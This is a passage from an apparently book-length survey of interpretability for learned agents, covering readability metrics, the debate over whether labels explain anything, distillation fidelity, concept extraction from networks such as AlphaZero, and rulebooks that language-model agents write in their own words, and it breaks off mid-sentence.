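Trials with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use measures that a computer can calculate by itself. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, produced about 40,000 small policies by imitating trained networks, then measured each policy's speed and size. The time a policy takes to choose an action is a proxy for how hard it would be for a person to work through one decision. The program's size in bytes is a proxy for how hard the whole policy would be to read.

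To compare the policies fairly, they first rewrote each one as plain Python, without loops or operations on whole lists of numbers, because a single line could otherwise hide thousands of calculations. When they skipped this step, policies of the same type got almost the same score regardless of size, although earlier studies with people had found that a model's size affects how readable it is.

The two measures give different results for decision trees, which were easier than neural networks by time but could be harder by size. This fits the researcher Zachary Lipton's 2018 point that a person needs to read only one path to follow one decision in a tree, but has to read the whole tree to know everything it might do. In an invented example of how large the difference can be, the tree has ten levels of questions, and the network has four inputs, four units in the middle and two outputs.

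| | Deep decision tree | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Work for one decision | 10 comparisons | 24 multiplications, some additions and a few comparisons |
| Content of the whole policy | 1,023 questions and 1,024 answers | 30 numbers |

A person could check one of the tree's decisions in a minute but might need a day to read the whole tree. The network fits on an index card but can still be hard to understand. In a common type of network, each of the four middle units is either off or on, so the 30 numbers amount to as many as 16 different formulas, and the reader has to work out which one applies in each situation. Neither time nor size measures this difficulty.

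The measures also treat the reader as if they were a computer. A processor multiplies two long decimals about as easily as it compares them, but a person does not, so measuring time makes networks look easier to follow than they are. Size can even reward bad writing. One of Kohler's programs, which drives a car up a hill, contains this line:

```
y1 = -0.205*s[0] + 22.592*s[1] - 0.63
```

Here `s[0]` is the car's position and `s[1]` is its velocity. Writing `position` and `velocity` instead would make the line clearer, but the extra bytes would make the program count as less readable.

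Kohler and colleagues support their measures by showing that they lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier studies with people, for example that trees are easier to follow than networks. This is a reasonable check on broad comparisons, but it does not show whether the measures can identify the more readable of two particular trees, because nobody read the policies and answered questions about them.

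The measurements are still useful for comparing simplicity with performance. The best combination of the two came from a small network in LunarLander and from a tree in the tennis-like game *Pong*. In *Seaquest*, where 180 numbers describe each state, none of the small policies played well enough to count as solving the game.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure readability more simply, by counting a tree's endpoints, or leaves. They remove parts of a tree that the agent seldom uses and check after each cut that it still performs well enough. In one version of LunarLander, a tree with 1,024 leaves earned an average reward of 236, one with 120 leaves earned 155, and one with 32 leaves earned 206. Results varied a lot from game to game, so the two smaller trees may not differ in performance, but a person could at least read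 all 32 leaves of the smallest.

Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that counting a tree's leaves ignores what its questions are about. They note that a large tree with clear questions may be easier to read than a small one with obscure questions, and that only studies with people can settle which measures are right. The Ms. Pac-Man and LunarLander examples show how much the clarity of the questions can matter.

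### The argument that labels explain nothing

All of this suggests that good names make rules easier to understand. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argues that much of this understanding is an illusion. His essay, *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), begins with a standard example of a readable model. It is a diagram with arrows showing that the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, that either of these can make a pavement wet, and that a wet pavement is slippery. The argument has three premises:

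1. A model's behaviour does not depend on its labels. With the same arrows and the same mathematics, the diagram could show that the season affects room temperature and exercise, that these affect how well someone sleeps, and that sleep affects their work the next day.
2. To interpret a model is to find out what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
3. Without the labels, this is no easier for a symbolic model than for a neural network. We can't check that a box called "tree" reliably represents trees any more easily than we can check it for a part of a network.

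So a symbolic model with labels is no better understood than a network. Wentworth suggests that the network is, if anything, safer, because nobody assumes they already know what a column of numbers means.

This concern is much older than deep learning. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised researchers for giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his warning that a researcher who does this is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, most of all himself. The online note *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes more of the passage, including his advice to call the program's main loop "G0034" and see whether anyone still believes that it understands something. Mitchell adds that researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure.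 Measuring the size of a file and calling it "interpretability" has the same problem.

Invented predicates make this problem worse, because someone has to name them after the learner has finished. This usually takes an expert. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proposes using language models instead and reports promising results on some hand-written rules. But even a sensible name can be misleading. In one program that predicts which professor advises which student, an unnamed relation, `r_1_1`, holds with some probability if the two have written a publication together as part of a project. The paper suggests calling it "collaborated on". That is easy to remember, but a reader who sees only the name would expect the relation to include people who have collaborated without publishing anything.

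Wentworth's first premise is true of a logic program, which runs the same way whatever its predicates are called. It is not always true of systems in which a language model reads the rules. In ADVENT, for example, a language model builds new poker concepts from earlier ones with names like `has_duplicate_rank`. The model would probably use that concept less well if it were called `p7`, even with the same definition. In such a system, a misleading name could mislead the agent as well as the reader.

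### Three replies

People who disagreed with the essay mostly accepted that labels can mislead but argued that symbolic models have other advantages, one being that they may have fewer parts. If a network needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers to do a job and a symbolic model needs five, a person can work out what the five mean by experimenting with them. If the network needs a quadrillion and the symbolic model a trillion, nobody can understand either. This reply shows that Wentworth's title is too strong for the small models people inspect today, though people still dispute whether very large symbolic models would keep the advantage.

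Another advantage is that we know how a symbolic model reaches its conclusions. In a logic program, if a rule's conditions hold, so does its conclusion. With a network, a reader has to discover what the calculation does as well as what the numbers stand for. According to the discussion under the essay, it would be great progress to find that a network was applying a known method of reasoning to a huge diagram of causes and effects, even if nobody could yet say what most of the boxes in the diagram meant. Someone who builds the diagram directly knows the method from the start. The counterargument is that a diagram by itself has much the same structure as a network, since each part depends on a few others. The advantage therefore comes from knowing the method of reasoning.

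The last reply is that people often choose the vocabulary. A programmer who defines `is_lava` also writes the code that decides when it is true, so the name describes something they built. New concepts inherit this meaning if the learner defines them in terms of the old ones. The lava agent's `p5` had an uninformative label, but anyone could work out from its definition that it means "moving into lava". This does not help with Drescher's hidden-state concepts, which have no such definition, or with predicates that a neural network evaluates. Hand-written names can also become wrong over time, and many software bugs occur because a variable no longer contains what its name suggests.

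This reply is the most convincing, but it changes the question. `is_lava` is trustworthy because a person designed it, and a person could in principle also design a small network by hand and know what each part does. So the important difference is between parts that people designed and parts that a system learned. Wentworth's argument works well against learned parts with attractive names, whether they are in a network or a logic program.

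### What is left when the names are gone

McDermott's advice is easy to try on the grid with the key and the door. Here are its five rules again, with a meaningless label for each predicate:

```
g1(A,K) :- g2(A), g3(K), g4(K,C), g5(A,C).
g6(D)   :- g2(A), g7(D), g3(K), g8(A,K), g9(A,D).
g10(A)  :- g2(A), g11(C), g5(A,C).
g12(A)  :- g2(A), g7(D), g9(A,D), not g13(A).
g13(A)  :- g2(A), g3(K), g8(A,K).
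```

Rules without names are still less obscure than a list of weights, because a patient reader can learn a fair amount from them. `g2` appears in every rule, so it probably refers to whoever or whatever is acting. `g13` means that A is related by `g8` to some `g3`. In the second and fourth rules, A is related by `g9` to a `g7`, and what follows depends on whether A has a `g3`. Given the facts, the reader can also work out every consequence, as students did with `q1` and `q2`.

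But the reader cannot tell that the rules are about a grid, because they fit a story about travel just as well. A traveller who visits the office that issues a visa obtains the visa. A border opens when a traveller arrives with a visa, and a traveller without one stays where they are. A traveller who visits a forbidden zone gets arrested. Muggleton and colleagues similarly turned a family relation into chemistry in their experiments. The reader can't even tell whether `g10` is good or bad, so they don't know whether an agent should look for a `g11` or avoid it.

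The exercise also exposes a gap that the English names had hidden. `g1` is "picks up" and `g8` is "holds". Anyone who reads the original rules assumes that an agent that picks up a key then holds it, but none of the five rules says so. With only these rules, a planning program would have no reason to fetch the key, because it could not conclude that picking up the key helps to open the door. The missing rule is

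```
next: holds(A,K) :- picks_up(A,K).
```

Readers supply part of an explanation themselves without noticing. Replacing the names in the rules with meaningless labels is an easy way to find out how much of the explanation is in the rules and how much comes from the reader.

### How to check a name

A name is a claim about when a predicate is true, and people can test it by changing the world. Suppose an agent has learned a predicate and someone has named it `has_key`. During training it becomes true whenever the agent picks up the key. But "has visited the cell where the key was" and "there is no key left on the floor" would become true at the same moment, so watching the agent play normally can't show which meaning is right. Unusual situations can:

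| Situation | "Holds a key" | "Has visited the key's cell" | "No key on the floor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the only key | True | True | True |
| The agent starts with the only key in its hand | True | False | True |
| Someone removes the only key before the agent reaches it | False | False | True |
| The agent picks up a key, and someone takes it away | False | True | True |
| The agent picks up one of two keys | True | True | False |

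If the predicate matches the first column in all five situations, the other two meanings are wrong. It could still have a fourth meaning that nobody thought of, such as "holds something yellow". The test gets stronger as people think of more alternatives, but it never rules out every other possible meaning.

This shows what the predicate responds to, but not whether the agent uses it. To find that out, someone can change the predicate without changing the world, for example by switching `has_key` on while the agent's hands are empty. Under the grid's rule for behaviour, an agent goes to the key if `has_key` is false, so an agent that uses this rule should now stop looking for the key. If it keeps looking, something else controls its search.

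Changing `has_key` would not make the model predict that the door opens, because the rule for `opens` checks `holds`, not `has_key`. The two predicates always agree in ordinary play, so a reader could easily take them for a single concept. Changing one of them shows that the agent uses `has_key` to guide its search and `holds` to predict what the door will do.

Both checks also work on a trained network, as Wentworth's argument would lead us to expect, but they take more preparation. Researchers first have to find out whether anything in the network plays the role of `has_key`, and where it is, whereas in a logic program a text search finds every rule that uses it.

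## Extracting rules and concepts from a trained network

Before trying to extract a world model from a trained network, we should ask whether it has one.

### Is there a world model to extract?

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that agents that can reach a wide range of goals need an internal model of the world. For these agents, the result contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that an agent needs no such model because it can keep looking at the world itself.

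The theorem is about agents that choose actions to reach a goal they are given. A goal can have several steps and can offer alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The number of steps is the goal's *depth*. An agent's *failure rate* measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8, an agent with a failure rate of 10% must reach it with probability at least 0.72.

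If an agent's failure rate stays within some bound below 100% on all goals up to some depth greater than one, its choices alone determine an approximate transition function for the environment, without any need to look inside the agent.

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Here is an invented version. Suppose a door falls shut and locks after every push, and pushing it with the key opens it with an unknown probability. We give the agent a goal with two alternatives:

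- step left, then push the door 10 times and have it open at most 5 times;
- step right, then push the door 10 times and have it open more than 5 times.

The agent's first step shows which alternative it has bet on. We then repeat the question with 6 in place of 5, then 7, and so on. If the true probability is 0.9, a perfect agent steps right for every number up to 8 and left from 9 onwards. From this switch we can work out that the probability is between about 0.84 and 0.93. With 100 pushes the switch comes at 90, and the range narrows to between about 0.894 and 0.904. Deeper goals therefore give a more accurate model. A less competent agent may sometimes choose the worse bet, but the lower its failure rate, the closer the odds must be for it to do so. For a low failure rate d and a large depth n, the error is of the order of

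```
d/√n + 1/n
```

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must also see the whole state and always respond to the same situation in the same way. The grid with the key doesn't meet these conditions, because the episode ends when the agent steps into lava and it can't reach any other state. An agent that sees only the room it is in doesn't meet them either. Even when the assumptions hold, an agent may know little about very rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect at immediate goals but incompetent at longer ones.

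They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate with depth at about the predicted rate.

This is a strong answer to whether a model exists, but it does not give an inspector readable rules. The procedure produces a table of probabilities, with 2,000 entries even for that small environment (20 states, five actions and 20 possible next states). The table also describes the environment rather than the agent's beliefs about it. The guarantee would not cover an agent that avoids all red floors because it mistakes them for lava, since that agent would fail at any goal on the far side of a red corridor. Yet this is just the sort of agent we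 want to understand. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model, right or wrong, but only if we assume that the agent has one and acts on it consistently.

The theorem also does not show that the agent uses a model to plan. It applies to any sufficiently competent agent, however it works inside, including an enormous table that lists the right action for every goal and history. Li and colleagues could object to calling such a table a model, as they did with the stored table for noughts and crosses.

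### Copying a network into a decision tree

Researchers usually extract rules by *distillation*, which means training a simpler model to copy a network's choices. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, did this for teams of simulated drones that look for targets and send each other short messages. They ran the drones' networks for 1,000 episodes and recorded 100,000 examples of a state and the action that followed. For each drone, a standard program then built a decision tree whose questions sort the states by action. On another 20,000 examples, they measured the *fidelity* of each tree:

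```
fidelity = states where tree and network choose the same action
           ----------------------------------------------------
                           all states tested
```

The average was 97.9%. Fidelity is a common measure of faithfulness, but it compares only the choices, not how the tree and the network arrive at them.

The trees scored this well only with features that people had designed. When their questions could refer only to the 14 raw numbers that each drone observes, fidelity was 78.2%. Farooq and Iqbal then designed 50 useful features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of other drones within range. As in inductive logic programming, the result depended heavily on the vocabulary that people supplied.

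If a tree disagreed with its network on the remaining 2.1% of steps, it would do so about four times in a full 200-step episode, and a single different move can lead to situations that the network would never have reached. Farooq and Iqbal therefore checked their conclusions on the original networks. Each tree has about 1,800 questions, too many for a person to read comfortably, but a program can analyse them. For teams of seven, this analysis put the trees' chance of a collision at no more than about 0.41%. The evidence about the networks themselves comes from simulations, in which the chance was 0.38%.

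Earning the same reward as a network is weaker evidence that a tree copies it than choosing the same actions. Ringer and Tokic distilled a network that earned an average of 149 in *LunarLander* into a tree that earned 233. The tree may be better at the task, but it is evidently not a close copy, and reading it could give a false idea of what the network does. For this reason, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures performance and agreement separately. In its balancing task, the action is an amount of turning force, and two models will rarely choose exactly the same amount. The paper therefore measures agreement with the average squared difference between the tree's and the network's outputs, and with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the tree does no better than always guessing the average.

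The result can also depend on what counts as agreement. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a network that switches connections in a power grid into a tree with 100 leaves. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, but agreement rose to 99.9% when they counted a match within the top three. A combination of 100 larger trees, with almost 200,000 nodes in all, matched the first choice only 63.3% of the time. The larger model probably did worse because the training examples were sampled at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions. The single tree chose the most common action, while the larger model may have mixed several together.

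### What 98% agreement can hide

Suppose a network makes an agent go to the door when it holds a key and search for a key when it doesn't. We record 100 states and compare the network with two possible rules:

| Number of states | Holds a key? | No key on the floor? | Network's choice | "If you hold a key, go to the door; otherwise search" | "If there is no key on the floor, go to the door; otherwise search" |
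|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Yes | Yes | Door | Door | Door |
| 38 | No | No | Search | Search | Search |
| 2 | Yes | No | Door | Door | Search |

The two features agree in 98 of the 100 states, so a rule based on either one will match the network at least 98% of the time, whichever feature the network uses. Only the other two states, in which the agent has picked up one of two keys, show that the network responds to holding a key. If those states were missing from the record, both rules would score 100%.

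The wrong rule is nearly perfect here because spare keys are rare. In a building full of spare keys, the rule would be wrong almost every time the agent held one. The same kind of coincidence can mislead the agent itself. One agent that learned to play *Pong* relied on the opponent's paddle, which usually lines up with the ball.

A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of which of two similar rules a network uses. It is more useful to report how often the network matches each rule in the states where the rules give different predictions. Here there are two such states, and the network matches the first rule in both and the second in neither. Two states is a small sample, but we can create more by putting extra keys in the grid.

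### Five laws of gravity

Another way to distinguish rules that fit the same record is to give the network a new task. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. The network takes no actions, so it is not an agent, but it is a good test case because the rule it might have learned can be written on one line.

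Researchers simulated 10 million series of planetary positions and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen had an R² above 0.9999.

Next, they trained the same network further, or *fine-tuned* it, to report the strength of the gravitational force on a planet. They made this fairly easy. The network saw the correct force at two points on each test orbit, and they tested it only in situations similar to ones in its training data. They then applied *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's answers. They did this for five samples of 1,000 answers each. In the formulas below, r is the distance between the planet and its sun, m1 and m2 are their masses, and ∝ means "is proportional to":

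```
True law:  F ∝ m1 x m2 / r²

Sample 1:  F ∝ (sin(1 / sin(r - 0.24)) + 1.45) x 1 / (1/r + m2)
Sample 2:  F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 x m1))
Sample 3:  F ∝ cos(sin(0.48 / m1))
Sample 4:  F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m1)
Sample 5:  F ∝ cos(cos(e^m2))
```

These laws are nonsense. According to three of them, gravity doesn't depend on distance, and none includes both masses and the distance.

Vafa and colleagues repeated the procedure with a simple program that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and estimated each force from the two most similar examples. The search found Newton's law from that program's answers in all five samples, so the search method did not cause the earlier failure.

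A broader test supported the same conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 small, artificial tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. If the network had organised its knowledge around those quantities, it should have given similar answers for orbits with similar values. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

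### What the formulas describe

All five formulas describe samples from the same fine-tuned network, which computes a single function, so they do not show that the network contains five laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues claim only that it behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. The search can combine addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, and it returns the best formula it finds even if no short formula fits well. The variation between the formulas is good evidence that the network's answers do not follow one simple law, but it does not show how the network calculates those answers.

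The formulas also come from a task that the original network never performed. It predicted positions, and it output forces only after 10,000 further training steps had changed its weights. The experiment therefore shows what the network could easily learn next. A network that already used Newton's law should need little further training to output forces correctly, so the failure is evidence against this one having used it. But the formulas do not describe how the network predicted orbits so accurately.

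Whether the network has a world model depends on the definition. Richens and colleagues count any sufficiently accurate approximation of what happens next as a world model. By that standard, the network has an excellent model of planetary motion. Vafa and colleagues also expect the knowledge to carry over to other questions about the same world. A network can predict accurately without meeting this second standard, but a person hoping to extract general rules needs it to meet both.

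Researchers trained several kinds of network to predict the next move in the board game *Othello*, and nearly all of the networks' top choices were legal moves. When they then fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some pieces wrong, yet the incorrect board often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had apparently learned the board only in as much detail as its original task required. If we extracted its concept of a board position and called it "the board", we would be crediting it with distinctions it doesn't make.

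### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that the orbit network failed partly because of how it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate symbol. The network therefore began training with no information about which intervals were close together. It had to learn this from examples, and it never did so very well. When Liu and colleagues used a linear function to read positions from the network's internal representation of the symbols, the R² was only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Since gravity depends on distance, a network that represents positions this poorly has little chance of calculating it.

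They therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. This let small errors grow quickly when a network used its own predictions to make further ones, and some simulated planets fell into the sun. Adding small random errors to the positions during training made the networks much better at recovering from mistakes.

The networks now predicted orbits well, but those that could see 100 earlier positions still did not represent force accurately. Liu and colleagues suspected that they saw too much of the past. Newton's law can predict the next position from the last two, roughly like this:

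```
next = 2 x current - previous + (time step)² x acceleration
```

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. Fitting an ellipse, on the other hand, is easier with a long stretch of the orbit. They trained networks that could see different numbers of past positions, then tested which quantities they could read from the networks' internal activity with a linear function:

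| Positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network saw only a short stretch of the past, it represented the quantities in Newton's account more accurately, and when it saw a long stretch, it represented those in Kepler's. It also predicted better with the long stretch, so anyone who chose the network that predicted best would get the one that represents ellipses.

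Both accounts are true of these orbits, so an inspector could find that the law of gravity fits the data every time and still be wrong about the network that is given 100 positions.

The study explains part of the original failure but does not reverse it. Liu and colleagues used a simpler world with one planet and a sun whose pull never varied, so they did not test whether a network can learn the role of mass. Their method for reading the networks also required them to know which quantities to look for, and it did not produce an equation. It shows that a network contains information about force, but not that the network uses it. The R² is about 0.9 in the other two cells of the table, so even a network that mainly fits ellipses contains a fair amount of information about force.

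### Concepts that people learn from examples

The researchers already knew about force and the shape of an ellipse. A very capable agent may also have concepts that people lack, and there is no obvious way to look for a concept nobody has thought of.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that researchers could predict many familiar human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

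Before AlphaZero moves, it compares many possible continuations of the game. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and recorded the network's activity at each position in them. This activity is a long list of numbers, over 16,000 in the layer they studied most. They then searched for a *concept vector* v, a second list of the same length, such that

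```
v · (activity in preferred line)  >=  v · (activity in rejected line)
```

at every step. The dot means multiplying each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adding up the results. The search favours vectors made up mostly of zeros, so that each concept involves only a small part of the network's activity. If the vector captures something real, such as "my pieces are becoming more active", the total should also be higher for AlphaZero's preferred plans in other positions where the same idea matters.

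This produces many vectors, and most are familiar or useless. To find the ones that could teach something, Schut and colleagues used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. They chose a version that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the best moves in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see whether it improved more than a student trained on random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

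They then filtered for novelty. They compared how well they could reconstruct each vector from patterns of activity in AlphaZero's own games and from patterns in games between grandmasters, and kept the vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 out of every 1,000 original vectors would survive both stages. The remaining concepts fit AlphaZero's play better than the recorded human play, but a person may still have had the same ideas.

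The last step was to teach the concepts to four grandmasters, who all held or had held world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

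| Grandmaster | Correct before studying the solutions | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, since it comes from only four people and about 100 answers. Some puzzles may have been easier than others, and there was no comparison group that studied solutions to unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned to look for surprising moves in general, although they think players at this level are less susceptible to this because they already search for such moves.

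### Does a concept taught by example count as stated?

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats. The pawn's new position weakens the black king, which later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers describe the concept as using tactical threats to gain long-term advantages, often by improving the position of one's pieces. They acknowledge that this description may be incomplete and that it is not obvious what the two puzzles have in common.

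The grandmasters could apply these concepts to new cases to some extent, as in a test of comprehensibility, but they had no rule to read. In the *Ms. Pac-Man* trial, by contrast, people had a decision tree to read but no way to tell what its numbers meant.

A person can't read the concept vector, though it could be called a statement because a computer can use it to test any position exactly. The grandmasters' understanding is useful to a person but isn't written down. An inspector therefore has no sentence to dispute, compare with the rules of chess or search for exceptions. To find out whether the concept fails in endgames, for instance, they would have to try many endgames. I think teaching by example transfers a concept without stating it, which leaves learners to state it themselves, and two learners might state it differently.

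### Changing a concept and watching the action

Even a well-taught concept might play no part in the agent's decisions. Researchers can test this by changing the concept inside the network, as with `has_key` in the grid. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, an earlier and longer version of the chess study. They shifted the network's activity slightly in the direction of a concept vector while it solved puzzles about that concept. This could improve its success rate, most of all for the vectors that had done best in other tests. The concepts were established chess themes from a standard set of puzzles, so the result supports the method of finding vectors but is only indirect evidence that AlphaZero uses the new concepts that the grandmasters studied.

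In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) reports many more interventions, on agents that play Go on a small, seven-by-seven board. Pravetz first trained a network to play, then sorted its internal activity into 64 groups of similar patterns and treated each group as a concept. A second network learned to choose moves using only the current group's number. In each of 500 positions, Pravetz replaced this number with five alternatives, one at a time. The chosen move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 interventions.

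The second network receives only the group number, so the concept is bound to influence its moves, and the 69.4% figure does not measure faithfulness. When a move stayed the same, the likely reason is that both groups led to that move or that the position left few legal alternatives. The experiment also tested only the second network, which Pravetz built to depend on the concepts, so the result is not evidence about the original one. The two networks won about equally often, at 99.1% and 98.5%, but as with the *LunarLander* tree, similar results do not show that they play the same way.

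Removing concepts one at a time was more informative. When Pravetz replaced the moves for one group, C16, with random legal moves, the agent's win rate fell from 100% to 51.8%, although C16 covered only 15.4% of positions. Doing this for the most common group, C47, which covered 33%, reduced the win rate only to 90.6%. An inspector with time to study only one concept would do better to choose C16, but could not have known this from its frequency.

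But nobody knows what C16 means. The groups have no names or definitions, and they depend partly on chance. When Pravetz repeated the sorting with different random starting points, the groupings had an agreement score of only 0.21, where 1 means identical and 0 means no more alike than chance. A second measure, more lenient about positions near the edge of a group, gave 0.59. Some of the structure is therefore stable, but someone who worked out what a group means might not find the same group next time.

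A high win rate does not guarantee useful concepts either. For one of the other agents, every position that came up in play fell into the same group, so the second network could not tell them apart. It still won 98% of its games with one fixed strategy that happened to beat this opponent.

The method failed on *Breakout*, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life, and the version restricted to 64 concepts earned 0.3, the same as random play. According to Pravetz, the method grouped images that looked alike even when the ball was moving in different directions, so the same concept could require opposite moves.

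## Rules that an agent states in its own words

A language-model agent can write down in English what it has learned, unlike Pravetz's Go agent, which had no way to explain what C16 meant. Many language-model agents now do this routinely.

### From notes to rulebooks

A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works as an agent, so it loses whatever it discovers in one attempt unless that is saved for the next. Transcripts can do this but soon become too long to reread. A simple solution is for the model to write a short note after each attempt. *Memento 3* mentions two earlier systems of this kind. Reflexion saves the model's comments on how an attempt went, and AutoManual organises the model's inferred rules into a manual.

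The rulebook in Memento 3 lists the environment's objects, the effects of actions, the apparent goal and the questions that are still open. After each action, the agent compares the result with its program's prediction. If the two differ, the language model decides whether the rule was wrong or the code failed to follow a correct rule. It rewrites the rulebook and then the code if the rule was wrong, and changes only the code otherwise. The system saves every version, so a reader can see earlier rules and what led the agent to revise them.

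In *Pong*, for example, the agent needed a rule for how fast the ball moves up or down after it hits a paddle. The rule went through three versions:

| Rule in the rulebook | What the agent then observed |
|---|---|
| The paddle has four bands, and a hit on any of them sends the ball up or down | A ball hit the centre and came back horizontally |
| A formula based on the distance from the paddle's centre, which allows horizontal returns | Balls came back with less vertical speed than the formula predicted |
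| A set of bands that is not symmetrical about the centre, with a vertical speed of at most 2 pixels per frame | The agent won 21–0, and learning stopped |

The formula is neater than the bands that replaced it but less accurate. The final program won all three test games 21–0 without further help from the language model. Replaying the record still revealed small errors in how it modeled the paddles' movement. The rulebook describes what the agent relies on to return the ball, which is not exactly how Pong works.

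Writing the rules in English may help readers more than it helps the agent. Memento 3 cleared all 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with 44% as many actions as people needed. When the researchers removed the English rulebook and kept the program, the agent still cleared all three games they tried. It took 677 actions instead of 617, which is a small difference given that each game was run only once.

A rulebook can also record uncertainty. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "boxes stop at walls" and "boxes stop at column 7" fit the record equally well, and the agent can write down both, whereas a program must implement one of them. A wrong choice may go unnoticed for a long time, because the agent plans with its own model and may never reach a situation that exposes the mistake. For example, an agent with a rule that red floors are deadly will not step on one to test it. Memento 3 can reduce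 this risk by keeping several rulebooks with different guesses and alternating which one it acts on. On one long game, using two rulebooks cut the number of actions from 899 to 597, again in a single comparison.

### Worlds with an answer key

Rulebooks are hard to grade in most environments because nobody has a complete list of the rules to compare them with. Liu's 56 text worlds avoid this problem. They contain 323 facts in total, five to eight per world, and each fact has a multiple-choice question. The names in the worlds are random made-up words, so a model can't guess what an object does from its name.

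In one world, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The rules, which the agent has to discover, are as follows:

- Two of the lamps show the correct settings for the dials, by being off, dim, bright or blinking.
- One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it.
- Completion works only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one further move first.
- If the agent has not completed the operation three moves after starting it, everything stops.
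- Four completions reach the goal.

Liu calls each attempt a *life*. A row of five marks shows the agent's progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark the agent reaches. The next life has the same rules but a different starting position, so the dial settings that worked last time no longer help.

For each world, Liu wrote a *designer's note* that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. The model used to check the worlds, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without a note and 95.8% with one. Some gap was inevitable because Liu admitted only worlds in which this model succeeded in at least eight of ten lives with the note and at most two of ten without it. The check still shows that the rules fit in 300 characters and that a model that reads them can usually act on them.

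Liu grades an agent's own note by giving another language model only the note and the questions. Each question includes "the note does not say" as an option. For example, the model might receive this invented note about the dials: "Press the first button to start. Set the dials to dim and bright, then press the second. Everything stops after six moves."

| Fact | What is in the note | Grade |
|---|---|---|
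| Which button starts the operation | The first | Right |
| How long the agent has | Six moves | Wrong |
| Where to find the dial settings | Nothing, only the settings from one life | Absent |
| What else must happen before completion | Nothing | Absent |
| How many completions reach the goal | Nothing | Absent |

Two grading models agreed on 91.1% of 1,591 such judgements.

### What gets lost between one note and the next

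Suppose an agent's note about the dials doesn't mention that the lamps show the settings. There are two possible reasons:

- **The agent never found the rule.** It saw the lamps change but didn't connect them with the dials.
- **The agent found the rule but left it out.** It read the lamps correctly while playing, then used its 300 characters for something else.

A note can also contain the rule and still mislead an inspector:

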